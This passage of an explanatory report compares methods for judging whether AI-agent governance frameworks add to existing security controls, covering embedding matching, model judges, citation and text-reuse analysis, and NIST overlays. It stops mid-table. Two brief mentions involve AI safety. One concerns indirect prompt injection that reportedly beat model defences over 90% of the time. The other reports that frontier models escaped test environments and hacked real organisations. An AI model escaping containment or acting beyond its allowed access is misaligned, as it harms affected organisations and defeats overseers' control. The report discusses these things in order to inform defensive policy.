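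An embedding model can match "log every tool call" with "keep a record of each action" even though the phrases share almost no words. It is much less reliable at distinguishing a sentence that says "must" from the same sentence with "may", because the two cover the same topic in nearly identical wording.

Some embedding models find matching controls much better than others. In *SMSI*, a university course project, Radaideh and Khreis (2026) tested several models against an expert crosswalk that links attack techniques to the SP 800-53 controls that counter them. Each model ranked the controls by their similarity to each of 94 techniques.

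| Method | Correct control ranked first | Correct control in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 3% | 40% |
| SecureBERT, trained on security text | 45% | 80% |
| SecureBERT after extra training on part of the crosswalk | 13% | 50% |
| ATTACK-BERT, trained on attack descriptions | 4% | 27% |
| MiniLM, a general-purpose model | 4% | 28% |

The general-purpose model did worse than TF-IDF. But when Radaideh and Khreis linked software vulnerabilities to attack techniques, MiniLM did best, ranking a correct technique in the top ten 58% of the time, while SecureBERT without extra training reached only 9%. A model's success on one pair of catalogues is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another. The links also meant that a control counters an attack, which is a looser relation than two requirements having the same content.

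Misses at these rates would cause a study to greatly overstate novelty. In the invented framework, two of the 20 requirements are wholly new. If a coder read only the top ten candidates for each requirement but judged those perfectly, SecureBERT's hit rate of 80% would leave about four of the other 18 requirements without their counterpart, and 28% of the requirements would appear new instead of 10%. The share would be 64% with TF-IDF and 75% with MiniLM.

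### False links and false validation

Embeddings also produce many wrong links. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) compared 31 security sources, ten of them about AI systems or agents, with Farinha's own catalogue of software security practices. It used MiniLM embeddings to link a passage to a catalogue element whenever their cosine similarity exceeded about 0.41, which produced 18,673 links. Farinha checked 30 of the embedding links to the catalogue's objectives and judged 63% to be wrong, compared with 17% of 30 links from a separate set that scripts had drafted and Farinha had reviewed. Because Farinha judged both samples and had already reviewed the second set, the gap may be overstated, but an independent check would have to reverse many of the judgments to close it.

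Farinha's correction of earlier results shows that tests of such links can produce misleadingly high agreement. Earlier papers on the catalogue reported 100% and 97% agreement between the embedding links and two published sets of cross-references. They counted two items as agreeing if any link from one fell in the same broad domain as any link from the other. Because there were only ten domains and each item's links reached about half of them, almost any two items would agree. When Farinha paired the items at random, agreement was still 98% and 97%.

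Agreement fell to 20% and 10% under a stricter test that required both items to have the same best-matching objective. The reviewed links did better on a similar test, with 43% of pairs sharing the same main objective, compared with 9% of random pairs. Any reported rate of agreement between a machine-made crosswalk and an expert one needs to be compared with the rate for random pairs, especially when the categories are broad.

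Thresholds can also overstate novelty. Among 404 items from five sources on AI and machine learning, 66% had at least one link above the threshold, so a study that treated the rest as new would have reported 34% novelty. Several language models and then Farinha reviewed the remaining 137 items and classified all of them as fitting within existing elements of the catalogue. Farinha may have been inclined to fit them in because the catalogue is Farinha's own, and its elements are broad enough that an item could fit one and still add a more specific duty. Even so, most of the 34% probably reflects unfamiliar wording.

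Weak matches are still worth reading because they can reveal gaps in a catalogue. The embeddings also identified 69 items from five sources that were only weakly similar to anything in the catalogue. Many concerned making text safe before software displays it. The catalogue covered this only for incoming data, so Farinha decided that an objective was missing and added one.

### What a middling score can mean

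Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, used embeddings to score 91 AI policies on five goals: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. They divided each policy into overlapping 200-word passages, compared every passage with 31 written criteria, and kept the score of the best-matching passage for each criterion. Most scores fell between 40 and 65 on a scale from 0 to 100.

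Carvão and colleagues interpret the lack of extreme scores as evidence that AI policies pursue several goals at once, but they acknowledge that embedding models can compress scores into a narrow range. Their figures suggest that this compression has a large effect. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, scored 50.3 on antitrust, while the AI section of the US National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy, scored 49.3. A score of about 50 therefore can't show that a document has much to do with antitrust.

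A middling score could have at least four causes:

- The texts share some of their content.
- They cover the same subject but require different things.
- They share only the general vocabulary of AI policy.
- One text is long, so its best passage had more chances to match.

Scoring some pairs that people know to be unrelated provides a baseline for judging other scores. If those pairs average 45, a score of 50 is little evidence of similarity, but a score of 65 may be strong evidence. Ranking scores within one document is also safer than comparing scores between documents. For 73 of the 91 policies, the highest-scoring goal was the one the team had originally filed the policy under.

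Even a high score wouldn't establish redundancy. Carvão and colleagues state that their scores measure whether a topic is present, not legal force, and don't distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts it or grants an exemption. "The agent may log every tool call" could therefore count as covering logging without requiring it, and a whole policy could score highly on human oversight by listing the systems that don't need it.

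Documents with more similar wording don't always repeat more facts. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) measured the average cosine similarity between passages in several document collections, then the share of individual facts that also appeared in another passage. US legal codes had higher average similarity than company financial reports (41% versus 35%), but a smaller share of their facts was repeated (25% versus 63%). Legal drafting uses the same phrases for different rules, and agent frameworks probably do too.

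Cho and Lee used a cosine similarity threshold only to find candidate pairs. They set it low, at 0.5, to miss few matches, then used a language model to classify whether the two facts in each pair were equivalent. The repetition figures therefore depend on the model's classifications. The method is still sensible, because cosine similarity is quick to calculate for every pair and a language model can check for differences that cosine similarity misses.

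### Language models as judges

Novelty depends on whether an organisation that already meets the baseline would have to do anything more, and a language model can answer that question. Given the two logging sentences, it can also explain that "may" removes the duty. This does not show that its answers are reliable across long documents.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from the Japan AI Safety Institute, tested five models on ten policy documents. It paired the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with each of the other nine, which included an ASEAN guide and South Korea's framework act on AI. ChatGPT-5.2 first extracted the activities in each document and sorted them into 15 categories, such as red-teaming, data quality and international cooperation. For each category, each of the five models then summarised both documents,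 described the differences and gave a similarity score from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). The score was 0 if either document had no activity in that category.

Three AI safety researchers used the same scale to score two of the nine pairs: the UK agenda with the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, and the UK agenda with the 2025 AI Action Plan. Semitsu and colleagues report that the models' scores differed from the researchers' by 1 to 2 points on average. They also published every human score, which allows two further comparisons.

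| Comparison | Average difference on the 0–5 scale |
|---|---|
| One annotator and another, executive order | 0.6 |
| One annotator and another, Action Plan | 1.0 |
| A model and an annotator | 1 to 2 |
| A score of 2 for every category, and an annotator | 1.1 |

The annotators largely agreed, though less so on the Action Plan. The last row is the strongest evidence against the models, because someone who gave every category a 2 without reading either document would have come about as close to the annotators as the best models did. The models' scores could still be useful, since a model that always scored 1.5 points too high could rank the categories correctly, which the average difference would not show. Semitsu and colleagues suspect poor calibration, because their prompts contained no worked examples or detailed scoring guide. All five models were open-weight and some were small, so the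 strongest current models may well do better.

The results probably look better than they would in ordinary use because all five models worked from the same extracted activities. A model that had to read the documents itself might miss an activity or put it in a different category, so complete automated comparisons would probably disagree more. An error in the shared extraction would also affect every model and every annotator, and no one could detect it from the scores. For example, if ChatGPT-5.2 had missed a document's only activity on data quality, that category would have scored 0 even though the document addressed it.

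Second, the three annotators saw model-written summaries and comparisons before they gave their scores. Because they were reacting to the same short text, their scores would tend to be closer to one another, and to the models' scores, than if they had read the original documents. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of model changes the result, but weaker evidence about how experts would compare the documents unaided.

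A score from 0 to 5 also doesn't show which document contains more, so it can't replace relation types such as "subset of" and "superset of".

### Consistency is not accuracy

Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote. This reduces random errors, but models can make the same mistakes. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models from different companies classified passages from privacy policies. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was 0.86, while their agreement with the majority label of human experts was 0.63. The lower figure was within the range of agreement among the human annotators, so the models did reasonably well, but reporting only the 0.86 would have overstated their accuracy.

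*Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (Meng, 2026) used three versions of one rule-based program to score 353 sentences of UNICEF guidance. The versions agreed almost perfectly, but their scores had correlations of only 0.21 and 0.40 with an outside measure of how often other governance documents mention auditing and accountability. The agreement doesn't show that the method works, because versions of the same method will usually agree either way.

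Some language models give inconsistent answers when they repeat a task. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) contains 101 pairs of life-science rules from different jurisdictions, each labelled by whether the two agree, diverge or leave the matter unaddressed. Two people labelled the pairs under different instructions and reached a kappa of 0.85, while a language model reached 0.54 in a test-retest check on 36 pairs. The people agreed almost perfectly on which pairs left a matter unaddressed (0.98), and less well on whether rules agreed or diverged (about 0.8). If the same holds for agent frameworks, people will find it easier to identify wholly new requirements than to decide whether a related requirement adds anything.

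Results are more encouraging for a simpler task. In *ReCon*, Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models check whether organisations' security policies addressed the 93 controls in the international standard ISO 27002. They concluded that models small enough to run on ordinary computers can agree well with human experts. The models were not given the standard's text and relied on what they had learned about it in training. That approach would fail for any framework published after a model's training, so a comparison of recent agent frameworks has to supply both texts.

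Missed links remain a problem even when the links a model proposes are good. In *Cyber Knowledge Completion Using Large Language Models*, Webb, Purohit and Meyur (2024) linked two catalogues of cyberattacks and checked the results against a small set of links they had labelled by hand. The table shows results for one of their embedding models, alone and with a language model reviewing the links it proposed.

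| Method | Correct links found | Proposed links that were correct | Known non-matches wrongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest candidate only | 12% | 63% | 6% |
| Five nearest candidates | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| Five nearest, reviewed by a language model | 24% | 60% | 13% |

The reviewing model removed many false links but also rejected some correct ones. It was a small version of Llama 3, which is far behind current models. Radaideh and Khreis used the newer Gemma 4 to link 419 vulnerabilities to attack techniques. Its first choice was correct 52% of the time, compared with 13% for the best embedding model on the same task, but its top five choices recovered only 35% of all the correct links. That may be enough for an analyst who needs one good lead, but a list of good leads can't establish that no counterpart exists, which a study of novelty requires.

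None of these studies had a model assign relation types between requirements for agents and a catalogue such as SP 800-53. They give reasons for caution, but no error rate that applies directly to such a crosswalk.

### Fixed rules as a check on a model

Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues propose a way to keep a model's mistakes out of a crosswalk. Their system, AspisAI, holds 26 requirements from ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme and the EU's data protection law. A language model proposes links between them, and a program with fixed rules accepts a link only if it meets three conditions:

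- Both requirements exist in the system.
- The relation type is one that the system allows.
- The link is consistent with references that NIST has published.

The program flags anything else as probably invented by the model. It gives the same result for the same proposal every time, so another team can repeat the check.

The first two conditions catch invented clause numbers and labels, but a link can meet both and still be wrong. Only the reference condition tests content, and it requires a link that NIST has already published. A correct link to a new agent framework would have no such reference, so the program would flag it as a probable invention. The method is therefore better at reproducing known crosswalks than at identifying what a new framework adds.

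Published references are hard to use as a standard. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of their own links with NIST's references, and only four matched exactly. The other three pointed to a different control in the same family. The team didn't count these as errors, although two controls in one family can require quite different things. The team has not yet tested the language model's proposals at scale, so nobody knows how many good links the rules would reject.

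### A procedure for using these tools

The evidence supports using software to find candidate matches and having people decide what those matches mean. A study of what share of requirements are new could proceed as follows.

1. Split both frameworks into single duties, and keep the actor, the conditions and words such as "must" and "may". Have a person check the list against the original documents, because later steps can't recover a duty that the extraction missed.
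2. Ask two people to map a sample of the new requirements by hand, without any software. This gives the team a set of known matches for testing the tools.
3. Search for candidates with both TF-IDF and embeddings, and combine the two lists. Set the threshold low, and lengthen the lists until they contain nearly all the known matches.
4. Give a language model both texts for each candidate pair. Ask what an organisation that already meets the baseline would still have to do, and have the model quote the words that support its answer.
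5. Use fixed rules to check that the clause numbers exist and that the quoted words appear in the documents. Send failures to a person instead of deleting the link.
6. Have two people assign each relation type independently. They should read the original clauses and record their own label before they see the model's answer.
7. For every requirement that still appears new, have a person read the relevant parts of the baseline in full. This also catches cases where several baseline elements together cover one requirement.
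8. Publish the model versions, prompts and thresholds, the proportion of known matches that the search found, and the result of the same test on random pairs.

The seventh step takes the most time per requirement, but it applies only to those with no accepted match. In the invented framework, a search that missed a fifth of the real counterparts would leave about six requirements to check by hand. Reading the baseline for those six would correct the apparent share of new requirements from 28% to 10%.

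## Citation and text-reuse analysis

Crosswalks, coverage scores and text comparison can show that two frameworks overlap, but not whether the later framework's drafters borrowed from the earlier one. Citations and copied wording are evidence of borrowing. They also help coders find passages that probably repeat older ones, but a requirement with neither isn't necessarily new.

### What a citation graph records

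In a citation graph, each document is a point, and an arrow runs from it to every document it cites. Analysts usually take three measures from the graph:

- Citation count: how many documents in the collection cite a given document.
- Co-citation: how many documents cite both of two given documents.
- Bibliographic coupling: how many references two documents share.

Co-citation depends on later publications, so a framework released last month will have almost no co-citations. Bibliographic coupling is available on the day of publication, which makes it more useful for agent frameworks.

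Long reference lists share more entries by chance, so analysts often adjust for length:

*coupling = shared references ÷ √(references in A × references in B)*

A coupling figure means little without its formula. Suppose document A has 20 references, document B has 10, and they share 8. Their coupling is 8 ÷ √(20 × 10), or 0.57. The most this pair could score is 10 ÷ √(20 × 10), or 0.71, because B has only 10 references to share. Jaccard overlap, applied to references instead of words, gives 8 ÷ 22, or 0.36.

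A coupling of 0.57 suggests that the two sets of drafters consulted many of the same sources. It does not mean that 57% of their requirements match, or that any do. Both documents could cite the EU AI Act and the NIST AI RMF, while A contains rules for logging tool calls and B contains guidance for company boards on assigning responsibility. Two frameworks with no references in common could also contain the same rule on least privilege, because their drafters learned it from different sources.

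A shared reference is also weaker evidence of a connection between two documents when most documents cite it. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) traces the sources cited in AI guidance for schools from 35 US states and Puerto Rico. The guidance is not about agents, but it presents a similar problem because many public bodies wrote about the same technology within about three years. Of the 36 documents, 29 cite FERPA, the federal law on student records, but two states may both cite it only because both are subject to it. A shared reference to an obscure technical report would be stronger evidence of a connection. Two-thirds of the 328 sources appear in only one document, and the average Jaccard overlap between two states' sources is just 0.13.

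### Why one framework cites another

Drafters cite other frameworks for at least four reasons, and only one of them bears directly on redundancy.

| Reason | Invented example | What it says about redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| To adopt a control | "Limit the agent's permissions as SP 800-53 control AC-6 requires." | The baseline already has this requirement, unless the new text changes it |
| To claim alignment | "This framework is consistent with ISO/IEC 42001." | Nothing until someone compares the requirements |
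| To criticise | "The AI RMF does not explain how to retire an agent's credentials." | Nothing directly, though it may point to an intended addition |
| As background | "Governments have begun to regulate AI, as the EU AI Act shows." | Nothing |

Only adoption makes one document's requirements part of another. A claim of alignment is the publisher's opinion that the two are compatible, and the links behind it can be loose, as Forrester's figures for AEGIS show. In a raw citation count, a criticism would count as a sign of repetition, even when the drafters are explaining what they have added.

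Coding citations by purpose can greatly reduce the estimate of acknowledged borrowing. Memon and colleagues found 61 citations from one state to another's guidance or related resources. The citing state acknowledged taking something specific in only eight (13%). For example, Wisconsin's guidance describes some material as "borrowed from" Washington, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI. The other 53 were entries in reference lists, footnotes or lists of resources. Counting all 61 would have overstated acknowledged borrowing more than sevenfold.

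The figure of eight depends on the judgement of one author, who did the coding and moved two citations into the adoption category on a second reading. The lead author also helped write Washington's guidance, which is among the most cited.

In a study of redundancy, coders should classify every mention separately, because drafters may cite one document for several reasons. Coders should also link each adoption to the requirement it supports and check whether the drafters changed what they adopted. Citation analysis would still find only the repetition that drafters acknowledge. In the worked example's invented framework, 13 of the 20 requirements restate the baseline. If the drafters credited a source for only five of those 13, citation analysis would miss the other eight.

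### Distortions in citation counts

Guidance documents often name or link to a source in the text without listing it at the end. Memon and colleagues therefore searched for both links and names. They found 36% of the final state-source pairs only through a link and 29% only through a name. Their method could identify laws only by name, so a search of links alone would have missed them.

A publisher with ten companion documents can also raise its own framework's ranking by citing it in each one. Memon and colleagues removed 811 links from states to their own websites, 12% of all the matches their searches returned. Removing self-citations makes sense for measuring influence, but a study of redundancy should keep and label them. If NIST repeats an SP 800-53 control in guidance on agents, the requirement is still not new, even though NIST wrote both documents.

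Citation counts also favour older documents. The AI RMF, for example, has had three more years than IMDA's agent framework to collect citations. A fairer measure is the share of later documents in the sample that cite a framework. A framework cited by 12 of 40 later documents would score 30%, and one cited by three of five would score 60%. The second score is less reliable because a single citation changes it by 20 points.

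Publication date does not fully explain how often a state's guidance is cited, however. Oregon, North Carolina and Washington all published guidance by January 2024 and are among the most cited states. California published in September 2023, before two of them, but only four states cite it.

### How text-reuse detection works

Drafters can also copy without citing. Text-reuse detection looks for long runs of the same words in the same order, whereas embeddings compare overall meaning. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, applied a method from genetic sequencing to bills in the US Congress. The process has five main steps:

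1. Split each document into sections.
2. Find pairs of sections that share an exact run of words. Wilkerson and colleagues used runs of ten.
3. Extend each match in both directions. Add points where the texts agree, subtract points where they differ or one has extra words, and stop when there are too many differences.
4. Remove standard phrases, or boilerplate, that appear in many documents.
5. Compare the dates of the documents that still match.

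Suppose software compares "The operator must log every tool call made by the agent" with "The deployer must log every tool call and message made by the agent". It gives two points for each matching word and subtracts one for each mismatch or extra word. Ten words match, one differs and two are extra, so the score is 20 − 1 − 2 = 17. The extra words, "and message", add the only new duty, but they lower the score by just two points. A person has to read the differences to see what the later drafters added. A search that requires at least ten identical words in a row would miss this pair, because the longest exact match is five words. Frameworks often state requirements in short sentences, so they would need a lower threshold than bills.

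Wilkerson and colleagues used the method to trace the sources of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law. Of its 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law. Congress's research service listed just 13 related bills, and five of those contributed nothing to the law. Official lists of related documents can therefore be a poor guide to where a text came from.

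The method also produces many false matches. The team labelled 3,400 matching passages by hand and found that only about 16% contained the same policy proposal, while the largest group was boilerplate. In tests, the software found 97% of the true matches, but 35% of the matches it reported were wrong, mostly because of boilerplate it had failed to remove. The team then improved the filter. The 97% applies only to passages that shared wording, so it doesn't measure how well the software finds proposals that drafters had completely reworded.

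Correctly matched passages can still impose different duties. An earlier Senate bill required employers to make "reasonable efforts" to provide a private place for employees to express breast milk, while the final law required employers to provide one. Wilkerson and colleagues reasonably counted this as one policy idea, but a study of novelty should record the later version as more demanding.

Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, applied a similar method to about 500,000 bills from US state legislatures. Instead of removing boilerplate, they reduced the score of any match that resembled many others:

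*adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to a sample of other matches)*

A match with a raw score of 100 and an average similarity of 0.7 would keep only 30 points. This reduction works well for legislation, where the most common phrases are mostly procedural. In security frameworks, a common phrase may be a real requirement, such as "grant the least privilege necessary". Reducing its score would hide the redundancy being measured, so a filter based on hand-labelled examples is safer.

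Linder and colleagues also tested whether their scores could predict which bills a national legislative organisation had listed as addressing the same policy. Pairs with high scores were usually listed together, but most of the listed pairs did not score highly. Overall, the method scored 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.15 from comparing vocabulary. Random guessing would score 0.06. Text-reuse detection is therefore useful for finding some copying, but it cannot reliably show that no copying took place.

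### Using dates to infer who copied whom

If two documents share a long passage, the drafters of the later document may have copied it from the earlier one or from a third document, or the publisher of the earlier document may have seen their unpublished draft. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove where an idea in the Affordable Care Act came from.

The direction of copying was unusually clear for that law. The bill that became the Act was a six-page measure about mortgages until the Senate replaced its contents, so earlier health bills could not have copied from it. Most laws go through several public versions, and copying can run in either direction. The same is true of agent frameworks, so analysts need the date each passage first became public as well as the date of the final document.

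*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2026) compared 1,804 US bills on AI with three model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. It counted a bill as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences had a close match in the bill.

| Publisher of the model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
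|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday, a human resources company | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| American Legislative Exchange Council | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills (1.4%) closely resembled any of the three models. But the Lawyers' Committee released its model only in December 2023, and four similar bills were introduced that year, some probably before the model. The committee may have borrowed from those bills, or both may have borrowed from an older text. Pham and colleagues analysed only the latest version of each bill, so legislators could also have added the wording after the model's release. We can't tell which explanation is right from the year of introduction alone.

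Much of the copied text in AI bills may not contain requirements. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on more than 600 bills, found that repetition within a state was common, but copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions. Two documents that share a definition can look alike without imposing the same duties.

Bills that follow an earlier model can also add to it. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that a Massachusetts bill on catastrophic risks reproduces text adopted in California, but that most other states' bills on the subject make additions of their own. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes an Illinois law as part of an apparently coordinated set of three. The law requires AI labs to have an independent third party audit their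 safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction does. Measuring the percentage of shared text would give this requirement little weight, even though complying with it could take a lot of work.

Copying also occurs in voluntary guidance. Memon and colleagues found that Wyoming's school guidance copies a template from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative, word for word. West Virginia and Utah adapted the same template. Across the states, the researchers found 88 sentences nearly identical to TeachAI's. Counting citations between states would not reveal this common source.

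### What exists for AI governance

Two reviews come close to a citation analysis of AI governance. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) examined nine literature reviews published between 2020 and 2024. Its abstract lists the EU AI Act and "NIST RMF" among the most cited frameworks, but the paper gives no citation counts. Its section on frameworks does not name the AI Act, and it names the NIST AI RMF based on two reviews that share two authors. One person selected the nine reviews, from only two computing libraries. This is weak evidence for a ranking, and it measures researchers' attention rather than what framework drafters used.

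Raji and Bashir's July 2026 review is specifically about agents. They narrowed more than 3,000 search results to 54 publications, then excluded 33 that had not been peer reviewed. Governments and companies rarely submit frameworks for peer review, so this rule would remove most of the documents that a citation graph of frameworks needs. Raji and Bashir looked for common themes in the remaining 21 papers but did not analyse their citations. They noticed that many authors rely on the same account of autonomy by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook. Citing the same source would give those papers some bibliographic coupling, but the source is background and doesn't show that they recommend the same safeguards.

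A limited search found no citation network of agent governance frameworks. The methods used for school guidance and legislation would make one feasible.

### A feasible study

The sample could be 30 agent frameworks published since January 2025, each with at least ten operational requirements. The baseline for each would be the EU AI Act, the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, SP 800-53 and any earlier framework in the sample. The team would need every public draft and version, with dates.

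The work would have three parts:

- Citations: two people independently classify every mention of another framework as adoption, alignment, criticism or background. They link each adoption to a requirement and report how often they agree.
- Text reuse: software searches all the documents for shared passages, starting with runs of about five words. People remove definitions and boilerplate, then record what the later drafters changed.
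- Requirements: two other people, who have not seen the citation or text-reuse results, compare ten randomly chosen requirements from each framework with its baseline. They label each one as restated, more specific, extended or new.

Thirty frameworks and four general instruments make only 561 pairs of documents, so computing time would not be a problem. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) suggests that a language model could speed up such work by searching a database of texts and running the similarity calculations. Most of the effort would go into labelling the 300 requirements.

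The team should decide in advance what counts as redundancy. A reasonable test is whether both coders label more than half of the 300 requirements as restated. Citations and shared passages would then help explain the result.

| Requirements that restate the baseline | Adoption citations and copied requirements | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Common | The frameworks are largely redundant, and drafters reused existing material |
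| More than half | Rare | The frameworks are largely redundant, but drafters reworded older requirements or reached them independently |
| Less than half | Common | Drafters often started from existing requirements and changed or added to them |
| Less than half | Rare | The frameworks mostly add to the baseline, with little sign of direct borrowing |

The second row would also show that citations and text reuse greatly underestimate redundancy in this field, so later studies that use them would need to compare the requirements by hand as well.

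## What agent-specific documents add to existing controls

People who advise governments on AI agents disagree about whether agents need new rules or extensions of old ones. Comparing agent-specific documents with the older controls they resemble is the most direct way to find out, though the answer varies by requirement.

### New rules or extensions of old ones

NIST's January 2026 request for information on agent security drew more than 80 substantive comments, which Riggs and colleagues summarised in May 2026 in NIST report AI 800-5. Commenters agreed that agents bring novel threats and that older practices need adapting. They also widely saw security as a barrier to adopting agents, and wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

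Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, read the filings for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They describe extending existing rules as the most common position. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and others asked NIST to add material on agents to the AI RMF, SP 800-53 and the Cybersecurity Framework instead of building a parallel framework. Wallsten and Lam name six organisations that hold this view but don't count the rest, so it is unclear how many filings support it. Large companies that have built compliance programmes on NIST's documents also have a commercial reason to prefer extending them.

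The argument for extending existing controls to agents is that an agent is still software. It runs on ordinary hardware, communicates over ordinary networks and faces many of the same attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the May 2026 edition of the six cyber agencies' joint guidance, calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advises organisations to secure agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. An organisation that does so can use the staff, audits and incident plans it already has. The safeguards commenters recommended most often were also familiar: least privilege, isolation and monitoring while the agent runs.

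The argument for new rules is that agents combine properties that older rules were not written to handle together. According to Wallsten and Lam, commenters pointed to unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, memory that persists between tasks, and long sequences of actions at machine speed. Rules for people are written for someone who can be trained and disciplined, while rules for software are often written for a program that does the same thing each time. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal rules and guidance on security incidents don't fit cases where an agent causes harm using access it legitimately holds.

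Both positions were common in the filings, and they are compatible, since someone can believe that agents are a different kind of system and still want NIST to describe the difference in an existing catalogue. A new threat also doesn't always need a new kind of safeguard. Commenters' leading concern was indirect prompt injection, and some cited attacks that got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. Several therefore wanted at least one layer outside the model that applies fixed rules. Although the threat is specific to language models, this safeguard closely resembles access enforcement (control AC-3 in SP 800-53), under which a system blocks anything its permissions don't allow.

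A requirement can also look newer than it is because of the technical design it names. Many commenters wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, and several promoted their own products or protocols as the foundation. Wallsten and Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses will become the default for every other company and give its developer a lasting advantage. They don't think capture by one company is a major problem now, because the commenters work at many different layers of the technology. Their warning still matters for measuring novelty, because a requirement that every agent have a unique identity may restate an old duty, even if requiring a particular naming service would oblige most companies to buy something.

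### How an overlay shows what is new

An overlay adapts an existing control catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance produced by tailoring a starting selection. NIST publishes these starting selections for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems and calls them "control baselines". They are called "starter sets" here to avoid confusion with the baseline for judging novelty.

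Tailoring leaves a record of each change. The table shows four entries from a hypothetical overlay for an agent that handles refunds.

| Overlay entry | Change to the catalogue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) applies to the refund agent | None | Restated |
| Audit records (AU-3) must include every tool call and the amount refunded | Adds detail | More specific |
| Rules of behaviour (PL-4), written for people, also apply to agents | Widens the scope | Extended |
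| Every permission that an agent passes on must be traceable to a person | Adds a control | New |

A stand-alone guide would probably list all four with equal weight, and a reader who didn't know SP 800-53 could not tell which one was new.

Overlays can still mislead because they can put a demanding new duty in the guidance under a control without changing the control's text. A comparison of control numbers alone would then show no change.

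Second, the result depends on whether the reader compares the overlay with a starter set or with the whole catalogue. AC-3(2), an enhancement in SP 800-53, requires two authorised people to approve actions that the organisation chooses. None of NIST's starter sets includes it, so an overlay that selected it for agents would create work for an organisation that follows a starter set, but would add nothing to the catalogue. The same is true of IA-9, which requires services and applications to have unique identities. Much of the material in agent documents may consist of optional controls like these, which most organisations have never had to adopt.

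NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five use cases, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. NIST planned to address the use cases one at a time and publish the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. To prepare for that draft, it released a discussion draft in January 2026 with an annotated outline for predictive AI (AI that produces forecasts and classifications).

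The project has since changed its name. According to its web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". In early December 2026, the page still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases, with no draft of either. Until NIST publishes them, readers have to compare the texts by hand to see what agent guidance adds to SP 800-53.

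NIST is focusing its planned overlays on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An agent that buys the wrong product with a valid company card may not harm any of the three, so even a complete set of overlays could omit duties that other agent documents contain.

### The documents

Some documents about agents come closer to giving instructions than others. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications ranks threats, so it is better suited to coverage scores. OWASP's agent guidance had the highest coverage score among 16 frameworks. In Ruan's comparison, UC Berkeley's profile contributes adversarial testing. Singapore's IMDA gives practical advice, most concretely on human approval and on limiting an agent's tools.

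Two documents from government agencies consist mainly of short instructions, so they are easy to compare with SP 800-53 clause by clause. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. Each part names its main audience, such as developers or operators, a detail that SP 800-53 leaves out. An appendix lists the general security measures an organisation should have in place before adopting agents.

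The other document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its ten voluntary practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say some may also suit organisations that deploy them. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that the document followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

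The agencies' citations give a first indication of how much is new. The first practice, on technical controls, contains ten recommendations. Eight cite at least one outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and one cites only NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61. The only one without a citation is to give agents instructions that state the scope of the task and any limits on it.

The presence or absence of a citation doesn't settle whether a recommendation is new. A citation shows only that the agencies saw a connection. For example, the recommendation to restrict communication between agents cites an outcome about protecting networks from unauthorised access, which doesn't mention agents that coordinate with each other. The recommendation without a citation resembles PL-4 in SP 800-53, under which an organisation gives people rules of behaviour before they use a system. Writing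 similar rules for agents extends that control, but the extension is weaker because an agent may not follow its instructions and a company can't discipline it.

### Six matters compared

The table compares the two documents on six points. One coder made the classification for this reference, in a single reading. The test for redundancy, here and throughout, is whether an organisation that already meets the older control would have to change anything.

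| Matter | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NIST, NSA and CISA | Nearest control in SP 800-53 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
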